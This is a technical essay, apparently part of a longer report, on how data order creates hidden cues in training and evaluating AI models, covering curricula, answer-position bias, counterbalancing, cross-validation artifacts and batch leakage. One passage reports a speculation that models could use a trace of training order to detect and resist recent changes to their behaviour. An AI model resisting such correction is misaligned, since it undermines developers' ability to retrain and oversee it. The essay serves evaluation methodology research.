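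A probe might also succeed by detecting something simpler, such as larger activations or greater confidence about recent names. To check this in a model trained in two stages, the team grouped the probe's training examples by six measures of the activations, including their overall size, and kept equal numbers from each stage in every group. For most of the last ten tokens of the question, the new probe did about as well as one trained on an equally small random sample. Balancing the stages on seven measures of the model's output, including its confidence, gave a similar result. Measures taken from 20 sampled continuations explained slightly more of the probe's success, since balancing on them lowered accuracy by several points at most positions.

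The post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* suggests another explanation. It found that activations in the later layers of the same Llama model reveal how strongly the model had just predicted the correct token. If the model has a lower loss on recent data, a probe could be detecting the lower loss. However, the team had also matched examples on the probability the model assigned to the preceding tokens, and this had almost no effect at most positions. That result counts against the explanation, although rough matching can leave small differences.

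### Shuffling afterwards

After the sixth stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for 30 more passes over all six sets shuffled together. This training did not reward the model for keeping the sets apart. The probe's accuracy on the first and last sets fell to about 63%, mostly in the first few passes. With about 1,000 test names, luck alone would rarely move a score more than three points from 50%. When the team shuffled the six sets together from the start, probes scored 50%.

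Shuffling the data later therefore does not undo the effect of an early order, at least within 30 passes. This is hard to explain by recency, since by then the model had trained on all the sets equally recently. The team suggests that the distinction between the sets persisted because it did not interfere with training.

Shuffled training did erase a weaker trace of the order in another experiment, where every name appeared in both of two training stages but with different questions in each. Probes identified which stage had contained a particular question with about 60% accuracy before the shuffled training and at chance level after it. Training order is therefore a bigger concern for a developer who introduces a whole group of names or topics late than for one who spreads each topic across the stages.

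### From a trace to a cue

A stage can become a cue if the right behaviour differs between stages. Suppose a bank trains a model on 1,000 honest companies, where the right answer is always "approve", and then on 1,000 companies with a record of fraud, where it is always "refuse". The bank wants the model to look for fraud in each company's description, but whether the model learned about a company early or late in training would also predict the right answer.

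Within each stage, giving the same answer every time is enough, so the model doesn't need either feature. The trace becomes useful only when the bank mixes the two sets, perhaps to stop the model from forgetting the first. A rule that read the trace as accurately as the best probes would then be right on about 90% of the companies. The trace faded in the shuffling experiment, where it had no use, but here keeping it would help reduce the loss. The model might still never use it, because the fraud record is a better predictor and the model could also memorise the answer for each company. Names the model had never seen lay at the opposite end of the line from the most recent ones, so a model that used the trace might treat a new fraudulent company like an early one and approve it.

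No experiment has yet shown a language model using this trace unprompted. In the nearest result, the team further trained the two-stage model to answer the question "Which training stage is this from?" for some of the names, and it then answered correctly for 79.8% of the others. This shows that the model can use the trace when trained to, but not that it does so in ordinary use. Krasheninnikov, summarising *Fresh in memory*, speculates that models could use the trace to detect and resist recent changes to their behaviour.

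### An order that made the date unnecessary

Order can displace an intended feature without any such trace. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, invented 25,000 people and wrote 1,000 records about each, dated from 2000 to 2024. The records gave facts such as the person's employer, which could change over the years. One model trained on each person's records in date order and another on the same records shuffled. The model trained on shuffled records could answer questions about any year. The model trained in date order did well only on the period it had just trained on and not on other years, even when the question named them.

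Zhao and Zhu explain this by how much the year helps the model during training:

R = lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year

Suppose someone has one employer for the first half of the period and another for the second. In date order, nearby records nearly always name the same employer, so the model can predict it without the year, and R is close to 0. In a shuffled batch with equal numbers of records from each half, the best prediction without the year gives each employer a probability of ½, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. With the year, the loss can fall to 0, so R is about 0.69. Training therefore strongly favors learning what the year means only when the records are shuffled.

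The chronological model had in effect learned to give the latest value, much like the rule of repeating the last label in the electricity record. This experiment is the closest to the bank example, but the model did not need to detect when it had learned something, because newer values could have overwritten older ones.

Chronological order also had benefits. Models trained on it needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new or corrected fact. If the records have no dates, their order is also the only evidence of which employer is current, so a model asked for the current employer should use the order. Zhao and Zhu got most of both advantages by shuffling the older records and keeping only the recent ones in date order.

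### Scoring and pacing

A curriculum is a planned order of training material, usually from easy to hard. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, describe a curriculum using two functions. A scoring function gives each example a difficulty. They scored each image by how reliably other networks classified it when those networks had not trained on it. A pacing function sets how many of the easiest examples are available at each step, and the program draws its batches at random from those.

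A schedule might use only the easiest 20% of images for the first 80% of training and all the images for the rest. Each easy image would then appear 21 times as often as each hard one (0.8/0.2 + 0.2 = 4.2, against 0.2). If the model improved, the cause might be the easy-to-hard order or starting with a small set and repeating it often.

Wu and colleagues therefore added a control with the same pacing but a random ranking of the images, so training began with a random 20% instead of the easiest 20%. They also tested the reverse ranking, with the hardest images first. They tried 180 pacing functions with each of the three rankings on two standard collections of small photographs.

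With so many schedules, some will beat ordinary training by luck. Wu and colleagues ran each schedule three times. To allow for luck, they also ran ordinary training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group as a baseline. No schedule did significantly better than this baseline. On one of the collections, the best average came from a random ranking. They conclude that any small gain came from the changing size of the training set and not from the order.

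Easy-first training did help when training was cut from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or 352. With 352 steps, the random ranking also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain there came from pacing. Easy-first training won by a wide margin when 20% to 80% of the labels were scrambled. But at two of the four noise levels, the best schedules left out the mislabelled images throughout. This is a gain from choosing better data, and comparison with the random ranking can't separate it from a gain from order, because the random ranking leaves out just as many images but not the same ones.

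Shuffling the data that a curriculum selected would separate the effect of the selection from the effect of the order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports this test for three curricula whose language models scored best before the end of training. For each one, the experimenters trained a new model on a shuffled copy of the data used up to that point. The new model did better than a model trained on all the data in random order, which suggests that leaving out the hardest text helped. The original ordered run did better still, but the experimenters had chosen the stopping point because that run scored best there, so its advantage may be partly luck.

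### Curricula for language models

Recent results for reasoning tasks are mixed. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic problems, measuring difficulty by features such as the number of reasoning steps. Every schedule had the same number of updates. Neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy order gave a consistent gain. On arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, for instance, Llama3.2-1B scored 3% before this training, 27% after training in random order and 28% after training from easy to hard.

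Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, found a different winner on each of three tasks. Their mixed schedule followed the curriculum but replaced half the examples at each stage with random ones:

| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
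| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

They explain the differences by how much training on one level of difficulty helps with another. For levels i and j, they define

relative transfer = (∇L_i · ∇L_j) / (∇L_i · ∇L_i)

The numerator is the product that determined whether training on one news article helped with another. A value of 1 means that a step on level j lowers the loss on level i as much as a step on level i itself would. On Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles kept helping with the easier ones. On the other two tasks it helped much less, so ending a curriculum with only hard problems did little to stop the model from forgetting the easy ones. A sampler that used these measurements to set when other levels were brought back beat all three schedules on every task, although it also had several adjustable settings that the schedules lacked.

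*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) reports that whether easy-first or hard-first training works better for mathematics depends on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty. With that many combinations, each order would probably do better in some of them by chance, which is the problem Wu and colleagues' baseline addresses.

Sorting pre-training data by difficulty can also sort it by type of text. Elgaar and Amiri trained models on the same 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by one of three properties of the vocabulary, such as how common the words are. Sorting by word frequency put much of the computer code early, medical abstracts near the middle and ordinary web pages late. Models trained in this order scored about 14 points lower than the random-order models on a test of phrases such as "at least". Elgaar and Amiri suggest that these models may have been given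 too little ordinary language early in training.

Elgaar and Amiri also reversed one of the other orders, which ranked texts by the variety of their verbs, and the models lost much of the accuracy they had gained from the original order. Direction therefore mattered, but the reason is unclear because reversing the difficulty also reversed the order of the sources. The differences between orders had mostly narrowed in models with 410 million parameters, which gives little reason to expect a large effect in today's far bigger models.

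*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) orders training examples by their estimated influence on the model. The best results from several versions, all trained on small amounts of data, beat random order by 12.42 points for one type of model and 4.62 for another. The mix of sources stayed fairly steady throughout training, so a changing mix is a less likely explanation for these gains.

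### When difficulty goes with the answer

A curriculum can also sort the answers. Suppose a model is learning to judge whether short programs contain a bug. Obvious bugs are easy to spot, but confirming that a program has none means checking every line, so the scoring function rates most correct programs as hard. Sorting 1,000 programs by difficulty might give this:

| | Easier half, shown first | Harder half, shown second |
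|---|---|---|
| Programs with a bug | 400 | 100 |
| Programs without a bug | 100 | 400 |

Like the pictures in the EEG study, the answers now come largely in blocks. A model that ignores the code and learns only which answer is currently more common will be right about 80% of the time in each half. Its loss can fall from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.50. When the harder half begins, its accuracy drops to 20% and its loss jumps to 1.33, until it learns to favour the other answer. Someone watching the loss might think the model had mastered the easy programs, struggled with the hard ones and then mastered those too.

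The final test can be just as misleading. The model finishes training with a tendency to answer "no bug". It would score 50% on a balanced test, but 80% on programs like those in the harder half, where a developer might look for the benefit of a curriculum. A model that had learned no more about finding bugs would score about 50% on that harder test if trained in random order, and 20% if trained from hard to easy. Both comparisons would seem to confirm that training from easy to hard works.

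The problem is smaller if the second stage draws on all 1,000 programs, as it would under Wu and colleagues' pacing, because the two answers are then equally common in that stage. Wu and colleagues also gave priority to class balance when they loaded images, so their ranking applied only within each class. With the same method, the first half in the example would contain the easiest 250 programs with a bug and the easiest 250 without one. Of those 250 correct programs, 150 would have to come from the harder half, so the curriculum would no longer run strictly from easy to hard. When the answers are free text, there is no short list of classes to balance, so the developer has to decide which properties of the answers to spread across the stages, such as length or whether they are refusals.

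## Controls that change the order

Balancing the answers within each stage of a curriculum is one of several controls that work by rearranging the items. These are the main ones:

| Control | What it removes | How to apply it to AI systems | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random draws | Links between one answer and the next | Draw the place of each right answer separately | Luck can make a short test lopsided |
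| Balanced orders | Lopsided answer keys | Put equally many right answers in each place | Earlier answers help predict later ones |
| Rotation | The gain from favouring one place | Ask each question once with each option in each place | Options keep the same neighbours |
| Balanced Latin square | The gain from favouring one place, and uneven neighbours | Use four chosen orders instead of four rotations | Effects of earlier items may not cancel |
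| Reshuffling on every pass | Fixed neighbours in training | Draw a new order for each pass through the data | Items return after uneven gaps |
| Mixing stages from the start | Traces of when the model learned something | Shuffle all the material together before training | Some material doesn't exist yet |
| Shuffling across processors | Clues from the rest of a batch | Group the two versions of an item with different companions | Some networks join the whole batch together |

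### Random or balanced

Suppose a tester independently randomizes the position of the right answer in each of 20 four-option questions. A blind predictor will then score no more than 25% on average, whatever it has memorized. But about 16% of the time, one of the four letters will hold at least nine of the right answers. A model that happened to favour that letter could score 45% without using the content of the questions.

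Balancing the letters prevents this. With five right answers under each letter, a model that always gives the same letter scores exactly 25%. The cost is that earlier answers now carry information about later ones, as in card counting. Suppose each letter is right exactly once in every group of four questions. A model that learns each right answer before the next question can pick a letter that hasn't come up yet in the group. It can expect

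1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.08

right answers out of four, or 52%. Limits on runs, such as those in Gellermann's criteria, leak information in the same way.

The choice between balancing the answers and drawing each one independently depends on whether the learner can find out earlier answers. A tester who sends each question in a separate call, gives no feedback and keeps the weights fixed can balance the answers, because the model cannot count them. If the model gets feedback and can remember it, as in online learning or when an agent keeps notes, drawing each answer independently is safer.

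With independent draws, luck affects the score less on longer tests. For a model that always answers A, the score has a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points with 20 questions and 1.4 with 1,000. If a test with feedback has to be short, the tester can give each of several fresh copies of the model its own independent order and average the scores, which halves the standard deviation when there are four orders.

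When a prompt contains worked examples, it is better to balance the positions of the correct answers among the examples and draw the position of the test question's answer separately. The examples reveal their answers, so balancing them together with the question can give away its answer. If the tester uses each of the letters A to D once across three examples and a question, and the examples' answers are A, C and D, the question's answer must be B.

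Shuffling the answer options spreads a model's preference for certain positions over all the options, so that it doesn't consistently favour one of them. The model is no less biased, however, and individual answers may still depend on the order. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests how language models respond to nuclear crises and arms-control scenarios, randomly reorders its five options on every run. In 29,580 answers about escalation, Claude chose the option listed first 22.1% of the time and the one listed second 18.8%. With that many answers, so uneven a spread is very unlikely to be due to chance.

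### Rotations and Latin squares

Counterbalancing deals with this by presenting the same item in several orders. Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) tests models on all 24. For the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, that would take about 337,000 calls. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) calls the full set "extremely costly" and uses smaller ones, such as the original order with its reverse, or the four rotations:

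ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC

The letters here stand for the options themselves, which are relabelled from top to bottom in each order the model sees. Every option appears once in every place, so a preference for one place helps them all equally. But the neighbours hardly change, with B coming directly after A in three of the four orders and never directly after C or D. If A is an obviously silly answer that makes whatever follows it look sensible, B will benefit three times and the others not at all.

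A balanced Latin square removes this problem without extra calls:

| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each option still appears once in each place and now directly follows each of the others exactly once. But the square doesn't balance everything. For instance, A comes exactly two places before B and D, but never two places before C.

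The saving is larger with more items. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) describes a study in which language models received ten approaches to therapy, which can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders. The experimenters used a balanced Latin square with ten orders and ran each order three times for each of 15 cases, for 450 runs per model. Every model received the same orders, so differences between models could not come from chance differences in the orders. With ten random orders, a given approach would have a 35% chance of never appearing in a given position. *ReVISit 2* (2025), a paper on software for user studies, makes the same point about random orders in studies with few participants.

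Testers may also need to counterbalance two things at once. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) presents pairs of questions in both orders and swaps which answer is labeled A, so each pair needs four versions. Without the label swap, a preference for the letter A could look like an effect of question order.

Averaging over orders removes the effect of earlier items only if doing X before Y has the same effect as doing Y before X, so that the two cancel. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) makes this assumption explicit. Suppose an agent that has done task X scores 20 points higher on task Y, but doing Y first doesn't help with X. Averaged over both orders, the score for Y is 10 points too high and the score for X is correct, so a comparison of the two tasks is wrong by 10 points even though the design is perfectly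 balanced.

Some options, such as "all of the above", can't be moved freely because they make no sense at the top of a list. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) found that 78 of 1,140 MMLU questions had such an option. It was the right answer in 41 of them, and in 37 of those 41 it was at D.

Questions whose right answer is "all of the above" or something similar can imitate position bias. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini scored each option without seeing the others, yet it was right on only 77.4% of questions whose answer was originally at D, compared with 83.5% to 86.6% for the other letters. Excluding the "all of the above" questions and similar ones raised the figure for D to 82.6%. Such answers are hard to judge without seeing the other options. A tester should leave these questions out of the rotation or keep that option last.

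### What rotation costs

Rotating four options takes four times as many calls. Hanna and Feng compared a single order with a majority vote over the four rotations, and with a single order in which they asked the model to reason first. These are the results on MMLU:

| Model | One order | Vote over four rotations | One order, with reasoning | Questions on which rotation changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
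| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 82.1% | 89.1% | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 85.4% | 86.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 61.9% | 65.6% | 54.7% |

The last column is for answers without reasoning. Voting improved accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points. A single call with reasoning did at least as well, although the answers were longer.

Reasoning also made Llama's accuracy almost equal for all four positions of the right answer. But rotating the options changed its answer on 53% of questions, so a model can have almost no overall preference for a position and still give unstable answers. Some of the changes may be unrelated to order, because hosted models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt.

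A vote over four orders also measures something different from a single answer. To estimate how well a model will serve users who ask it once, a tester should score the answers from each order separately and average the accuracies.

Combining answers over several orders makes a larger difference in very small models. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 1,200 questions. The smaller model averaged 49.4% on single orders and 54.8% when they combined its answer probabilities over four rotations. The larger model rose from 67.4% to 71.2%.

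They also found that rotation leaves some sensitivity to order. They reversed the options, rotated the reversed list, and compared the combined answers from the two sets of four orders. The smaller model's answers differed on 19% of questions and the larger one's on 15%. Each set puts every option in every place once, so a simple preference for one place should mostly cancel out. The options have different neighbours in the two sets, which might explain some of the disagreement.

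Khan and colleagues suggest a way for people who run models on their own computers to offset the extra calls. In their tests, storing the weights in 6 bits instead of 16 reduced the data read per call by 61% without lowering accuracy. Running the compressed model on two orders therefore requires reading less data than running the original on one.

Exact balance may not matter much if the tester uses several orders. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, studied language models that grade texts by choosing from a list of described scores. In one dataset, Gemma-3-27B chose the last score on the list 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, averaged over balanced orders. Each model graded each text ten times, using ten balanced orders, ten random orders or the same order every time. In 10 of 12 comparisons, grades from balanced and random orders agreed about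 equally well with those of human graders. Balanced orders did better than a fixed order in eight comparisons, mostly for strongly biased models. Where using several orders helped, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

Their balanced set was five rotations of the scores 1 to 5 and five rotations of the reversed list. In these ten orders, 3 appears only next to 2 or 4. Balancing all the neighbours for an odd number of options normally requires a pair of Latin squares, which here would also take ten orders.

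With frontier models, one shuffled order may be enough to check for a problem. Ku found that when the options of law school admission questions were shuffled, leading models switched between right and wrong answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, compared with 25% to 30% for small models. The switches went about equally in both directions, so the small models' scores hardly moved. Ku attributes the switches to randomness in the answers. Repeating the original order would show how many occur without shuffling.

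For longer inputs, a tester can move only the relevant item. Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and tried that document in five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Testing five positions requires far fewer runs than testing 20 rotations, but it doesn't test the order of the other 19 documents.

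### A balanced design that scores zero

Researchers developed counterbalancing for comparing averages. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) shows that counterbalancing can fail completely with cross-validation, which involves repeatedly training a classifier on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

In their example, an experimenter scans someone's brain in four runs. Each run has one trial of condition A and one of condition B, and the order is AB in two runs and BA in the other two. Suppose the brain responds identically to both conditions, but the signal is always 10 on the first trial of a run and 20 on the second:

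| Run | Order | Signal for A | Signal for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | AB | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | BA | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | BA | 20 | 10 |

The average is 15 for both conditions. A comparison of averages correctly finds no difference, so counterbalancing has done its job.

Suppose the experimenter trains a classifier on runs 2, 3 and 4 and tests it on run 1. In the training runs, A averages (10 + 20 + 20)/3 = 16.7 and B averages (20 + 10 + 10)/3 = 13.3, so the classifier learns that a high signal means A. In run 1, the high signal belongs to B, so the classifier gets both trials wrong. The same happens whichever run the experimenter holds out, because two of the three training runs always have the opposite order to the test run. The classifier scores 0%, although guessing would score 50%.

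Adding runs makes the misleading difference smaller but doesn't remove it. With m runs in each order, the training averages differ by

10/(2m − 1)

The difference is 3.3 with four runs and 0.5 with 20. Without noise, even the smaller difference would produce a score of 0%. Noise in real data would bring the score closer to 50%, but Görgen and colleagues warn that the remaining bias can still be statistically significant or hide a real effect.

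The same problem could arise in research on language models. Suppose a researcher collects conversations that each contain one true and one false statement, with the true one first in half of them. The researcher trains a probe on the model's activations to distinguish the true statements from the false ones, holding out one conversation at a time. If the activations depend on position and not on truth, the probe will tend to score below 50%. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model's representation of truth is unstable.

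Balanced labels can cause a similar failure even when order has no effect. If a dataset has ten As and ten Bs, holding out one A leaves nine As and ten Bs. Whichever item is held out, its label becomes the less common one in the training set, so a model that always predicts the more common label will be wrong every time.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured the effect with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With N examples whose labels are 0 or 1 and average μ, holding out an example with label y leaves a training average of

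(μN − y)/(N − 1)

The training average is lower when y is 1, so a useless model that outputs the negative of that average gets a perfect AUC of 1. Ordinary models tend to predict values close to the training average instead. On random data, where a fair test would give 0.5, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23.

One remedy is to drop a random training example whose label is the opposite of the held-out example's. Every training set then has the same average label, and the AUC on random data returned to 0.5. Across 49 real datasets, the median AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

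### Running the same analysis on the design

The separate check that researchers often use to look for hidden influences can miss them. In the four-run example, suppose the person takes 100 milliseconds to respond on every first trial and 200 on every second. A standard comparison of averages would show no difference in response time between A and B, and the experimenter might conclude that the order had done no harm.

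Görgen and colleagues recommend using exactly the same analysis for the check as for the main data. The experimenter replaces the brain signal with a variable from the design and runs the classifier as before:

| Numbers given to the classifier | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Condition (A = 1, B = 2) | 100% | 100% |
| Number of the run | 50% | 50% |
| Place within the run | 50% | 0% |
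| Random numbers | About 50% | About 50% |

The condition gives 100% accuracy, so the analysis can detect a real effect. Position within the run should make no difference but gives 0%, which identifies the problem. These tests need no brain data, so the experimenter can run them before recruiting anyone. Görgen and colleagues also suggest using each variable's value from the previous trial, which could reveal a sequence cue.

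The method can also test a proposed remedy, such as flipping a coin to set the order of each run. The average score is then 50%, but a single experiment with four runs never gives 50%, which is an extreme example of how chance can skew short random tests. The score is 0% if each order is used in two runs (probability 3/8), 75% if three runs share an order (1/2), and 100% if all four do (1/8).

A better remedy is to keep the balanced design and hold out two runs at a time, one in each order. The training data then also contain one run in each order, so A and B have the same average and the score is 50% in every experiment.

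When researchers can't balance a nuisance variable, they can sometimes train with one version of it and test with another. Hebart's teaching slides, *Design of MVPA Studies*, recommend this only if nothing better is possible, because it leaves less data for training. In the four-run example, the experimenter could train on the AB runs and test on the BA runs. A classifier that used only position would score 0%, and one that used only the condition would score 100%.

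The same analysis approach can reveal problems nobody suspected. In a second example from Görgen and colleagues, people pressed a left button 12 times per run and a right button three times. The researchers averaged the trials for each button before training the classifier. When they ran the whole analysis on random numbers 10,000 times, 33% of the results were statistically significant instead of the expected 5%. Averages of three trials vary more than averages of 12, and the classifier could use that difference. With equal numbers of trials, the rate fell to 5.4%.

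A failed check shows that the analysis is vulnerable to a variable, not that the variable affected the actual data. Passing every check is reassuring only about the variables the researcher thought to include.

### Corrections after the data are in

Researchers sometimes notice a confound, a variable that correlates with the right answer and also affects the data, only after collecting the data. They may then try to remove it. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte tested two common corrections in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. They trained classifiers to distinguish men from women using brain scans of 217 people. Brain size was the confound, because men's brains are larger on average.

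One correction discarded people until brain size was no longer associated with gender. This removed 40% to 46% of them, depending on the type of scan. The classifier's score often rose, although having fewer people and no help from brain size should have lowered it. The discarded people tended to be harder to classify. In a simulation chosen from 1,000 to show the effect clearly, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.80. The classifier misclassified 75% of the discarded cases and 20% of those kept.

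When a multiple-choice test has more correct answers under some letters than others, dropping questions to balance the letters could be a similar mistake if the dropped questions are harder than the rest. Reordering the options avoids this by keeping every question.

The other correction was to estimate how each brain measurement changes with brain size and subtract that part. When Snoek and colleagues made the estimate from all 217 people, the classifier often scored below chance. The subtraction leaves the measurements less correlated with gender across the whole dataset than they would normally be by luck. A measurement that happens to be higher for men in the training part therefore tends to be lower for men in the test part, much as in the four-run example. In simulated data without real signal, accuracy could fall to 0%. Estimating the correction from the training part alone, then applying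 it to both parts, brought accuracy back to chance.

This repair is unsafe for some kinds of model. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, show that subtraction can put the confound into the data even when researchers estimate the amount to subtract only from the training data. Suppose a yes/no feature, coded 1 or 0, averages 0.50 in one group and 0.52 in another. Subtracting each group's average turns the values into 0.50 and −0.50 in the first group and 0.48 and −0.52 in the second. A decision tree, which splits data at exact thresholds, can then identify the group from these values.

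Hamdan and colleagues tested the worst case by using the correct answer itself as the confound. The task was to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account. Correcting for the confound raised a small decision tree's AUC from 0.75 to 0.98. They then shuffled each feature among the customers, which destroyed any real information in the features. The AUC was 0.52 without the correction but still 0.98 with it. Real confounds are weaker, but when they simulated weaker confounds, performance still rose suspiciously after correction in five of ten datasets.

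Correcting for time in a block design carries the same risk, because the time reveals the class. Shuffling the features before the correction is a good check, since any accuracy well above chance must then come from the correction. But this check can miss some leaks, as it did in another of their examples.

*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* combines correction with the same analysis approach. After each correction, the researchers tested whether the brain scans still predicted sex and recruitment site, and whether sex and site still predicted drinking.

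### Shuffling during training

A fixed training order gives every item the same neighbours on each pass, which can lead a model to anticipate items before they return. Drawing a new order for every pass prevents this. The developer should also change which items share a batch, because shuffling only the order of the batches leaves the same items together.

The training loss can still rise and fall within a pass because the gaps between repeats are uneven. Drawing items at random with replacement avoids this, but after as many draws as there are items, about 37% of them will not have appeared. Testing on separate data is a simpler way to avoid misreading the loss.

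A developer has to shuffle the stages together from the start, since a trace of the original order can persist after later shuffling. This is often impossible because the later material didn't exist when training began. The developer can instead break the link between the stage and the right answer. In the bank example, this would mean including some fraudulent companies in the first stage and some honest ones in the second. The model could still keep a trace of when it learned about a company, but the trace would no longer predict whether to approve it.

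Shuffling can also remove information that the model needs, such as which employer is current in a set of undated records. Adding dates before shuffling solves that problem.

A batch can provide a cue as well. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal value x using the other items in the batch:

x′ = (x − batch average) / (batch standard deviation)

The network's output for one picture therefore depends partly on the others in its batch. This dependence can become another hidden cue when batches are balanced by class. If every batch contains one picture from each of ten classes, nine easy pictures could help to identify the tenth. *Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure* (2018) reports that results on class-balanced test batches improved when different crops of a picture went into different batches, so the other pictures in a batch affected how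 each one was classified.

In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), He and colleagues describe a model, MoCo, that seemed to use this channel during training. The model has to match one altered version of a picture, the query, to another, the key, among many wrong candidates. This is meant to teach it what the two versions have in common. With batch normalisation, the model quickly reached a low loss without learning good representations. He and colleagues suggest that information was leaking between the items in a batch.

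The network was trained on several processors, each of which normalised its own share of the batch. If a query and its key are normalised with the same other images, the same averages affect both in a similar way. The wrong candidates come from earlier batches and lack this similarity, so the network can find the right key without recognising the picture.

He and colleagues solved this with "shuffling BN", which shuffles the keys before dividing them among the processors and restores their order afterwards. The queries keep their original order, so a query and its key are usually processed alongside different examples, and the averages no longer identify the match.

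Whether shuffling works depends on how the network handles a batch. *GraphMoco* (2023) reports that shuffling did not stop the cheating in a graph network, because the network joins all the graphs in a batch into one before processing them. Shuffling earlier, when the program assembled the data, did stop it.

Developers can also leave the order unchanged and prevent the cue from reaching the model. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists several ways to do this, including normalising each item by itself, calculating averages across all processors, and using running averages from earlier batches for one of the two versions. Normalising each item by itself is the most thorough because the other items then have no effect on it.

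### Where the order has to stay

Shuffling the electricity record would stop each label from predicting the next, but it would also remove the changes over time that the test is meant to include. A model that did well on the shuffled record might fail on real prices, which arrive in order. Shuffling the photo streams would cause the same problem, but testing on photos further ahead in the stream weakens the cue while keeping the order intact.

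The steps of a long agent task usually can't be reordered. For example, a programmer has to write a function before testing it. A tester can reorder whole tasks, but each order needs a fresh copy of the agent, without notes from the other orders. For ten tasks of two hours each, a balanced Latin square would use ten orders and take 200 hours of work for each agent tested. The average score may still be misleading if the agent learns more from one task than from another. Reporting the score for each order would show how much the scores vary.

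Skills that build on one another are a less certain case. It makes little sense to teach a child long division before subtraction, but training language models from easy to hard has had mixed results. A developer who believes an order is necessary can test it against training on a shuffled copy of the same material. If the order helps, the developer can keep the sequence of skills but shuffle the problems within each one, spreading the different answers evenly through every stage.

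## Controls that measure what order alone can earn

A tester who has to keep an order, or who has already collected the results, can instead estimate how much of the score the order could explain. If the tester knows the procedure that produced the order, the bound B gives that estimate directly. Often nobody knows the procedure, as with an old benchmark file or a stream of real events, so the tester has to look for patterns in the answers.

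### Order-only baselines

An order-only baseline is a predictor that uses only each item's position and the correct answers to earlier items. The tester trains it to find patterns in presentation order on one part of the data, then scores its predictions on another. The baseline should get only information the real learner had, so if the learner received no feedback, the baseline should use position alone.

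Repeating the last label is the simplest baseline, but it misses many patterns. In double alternation (AABBAABB), a predictor that uses only the last label is 50% accurate, and so is one that uses only whether the item's number is odd or even. A predictor that uses both is right on every item after the first, because the label changes on odd-numbered items and stays the same on even-numbered ones.

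Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, added a similar hidden cue to a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They put a code word in each sentence of a pair. The two words together revealed the answer, but a model that saw only one sentence couldn't use the code. A baseline that scores at chance therefore rules out only the patterns it could have found. In the original dataset, a model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time, and adding a single noun from the first raised this to 74.6%.

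The baseline should also be about as capable as the model under test. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* describes an attempt to clean up 11,990 exam questions for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each question eight times from the answer options alone, presented in random orders, and the clean-up dropped every question Haiku got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on them, also without seeing the questions. The clues were in the wording of the options, but a weak model could just as easily miss a pattern in their order.

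Training a baseline can also expose patterns that it would otherwise miss. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, looked for patterns in the text of tests that are meant to require pictures or video. Without training, a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, gave the right option an average probability of 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of one test, VSI-Bench, and 24.2% on another, MMStar. They then trained it on four-fifths of each test and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had scored it on every question. The figures rose to 39.1% and 29.5%, so VSI-Bench contained many more patterns than the untrained model's score had suggested. Brown and colleagues treat such a score as a lower bound, since a stronger model might find more. The procedure took about 36 minutes on one processor for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

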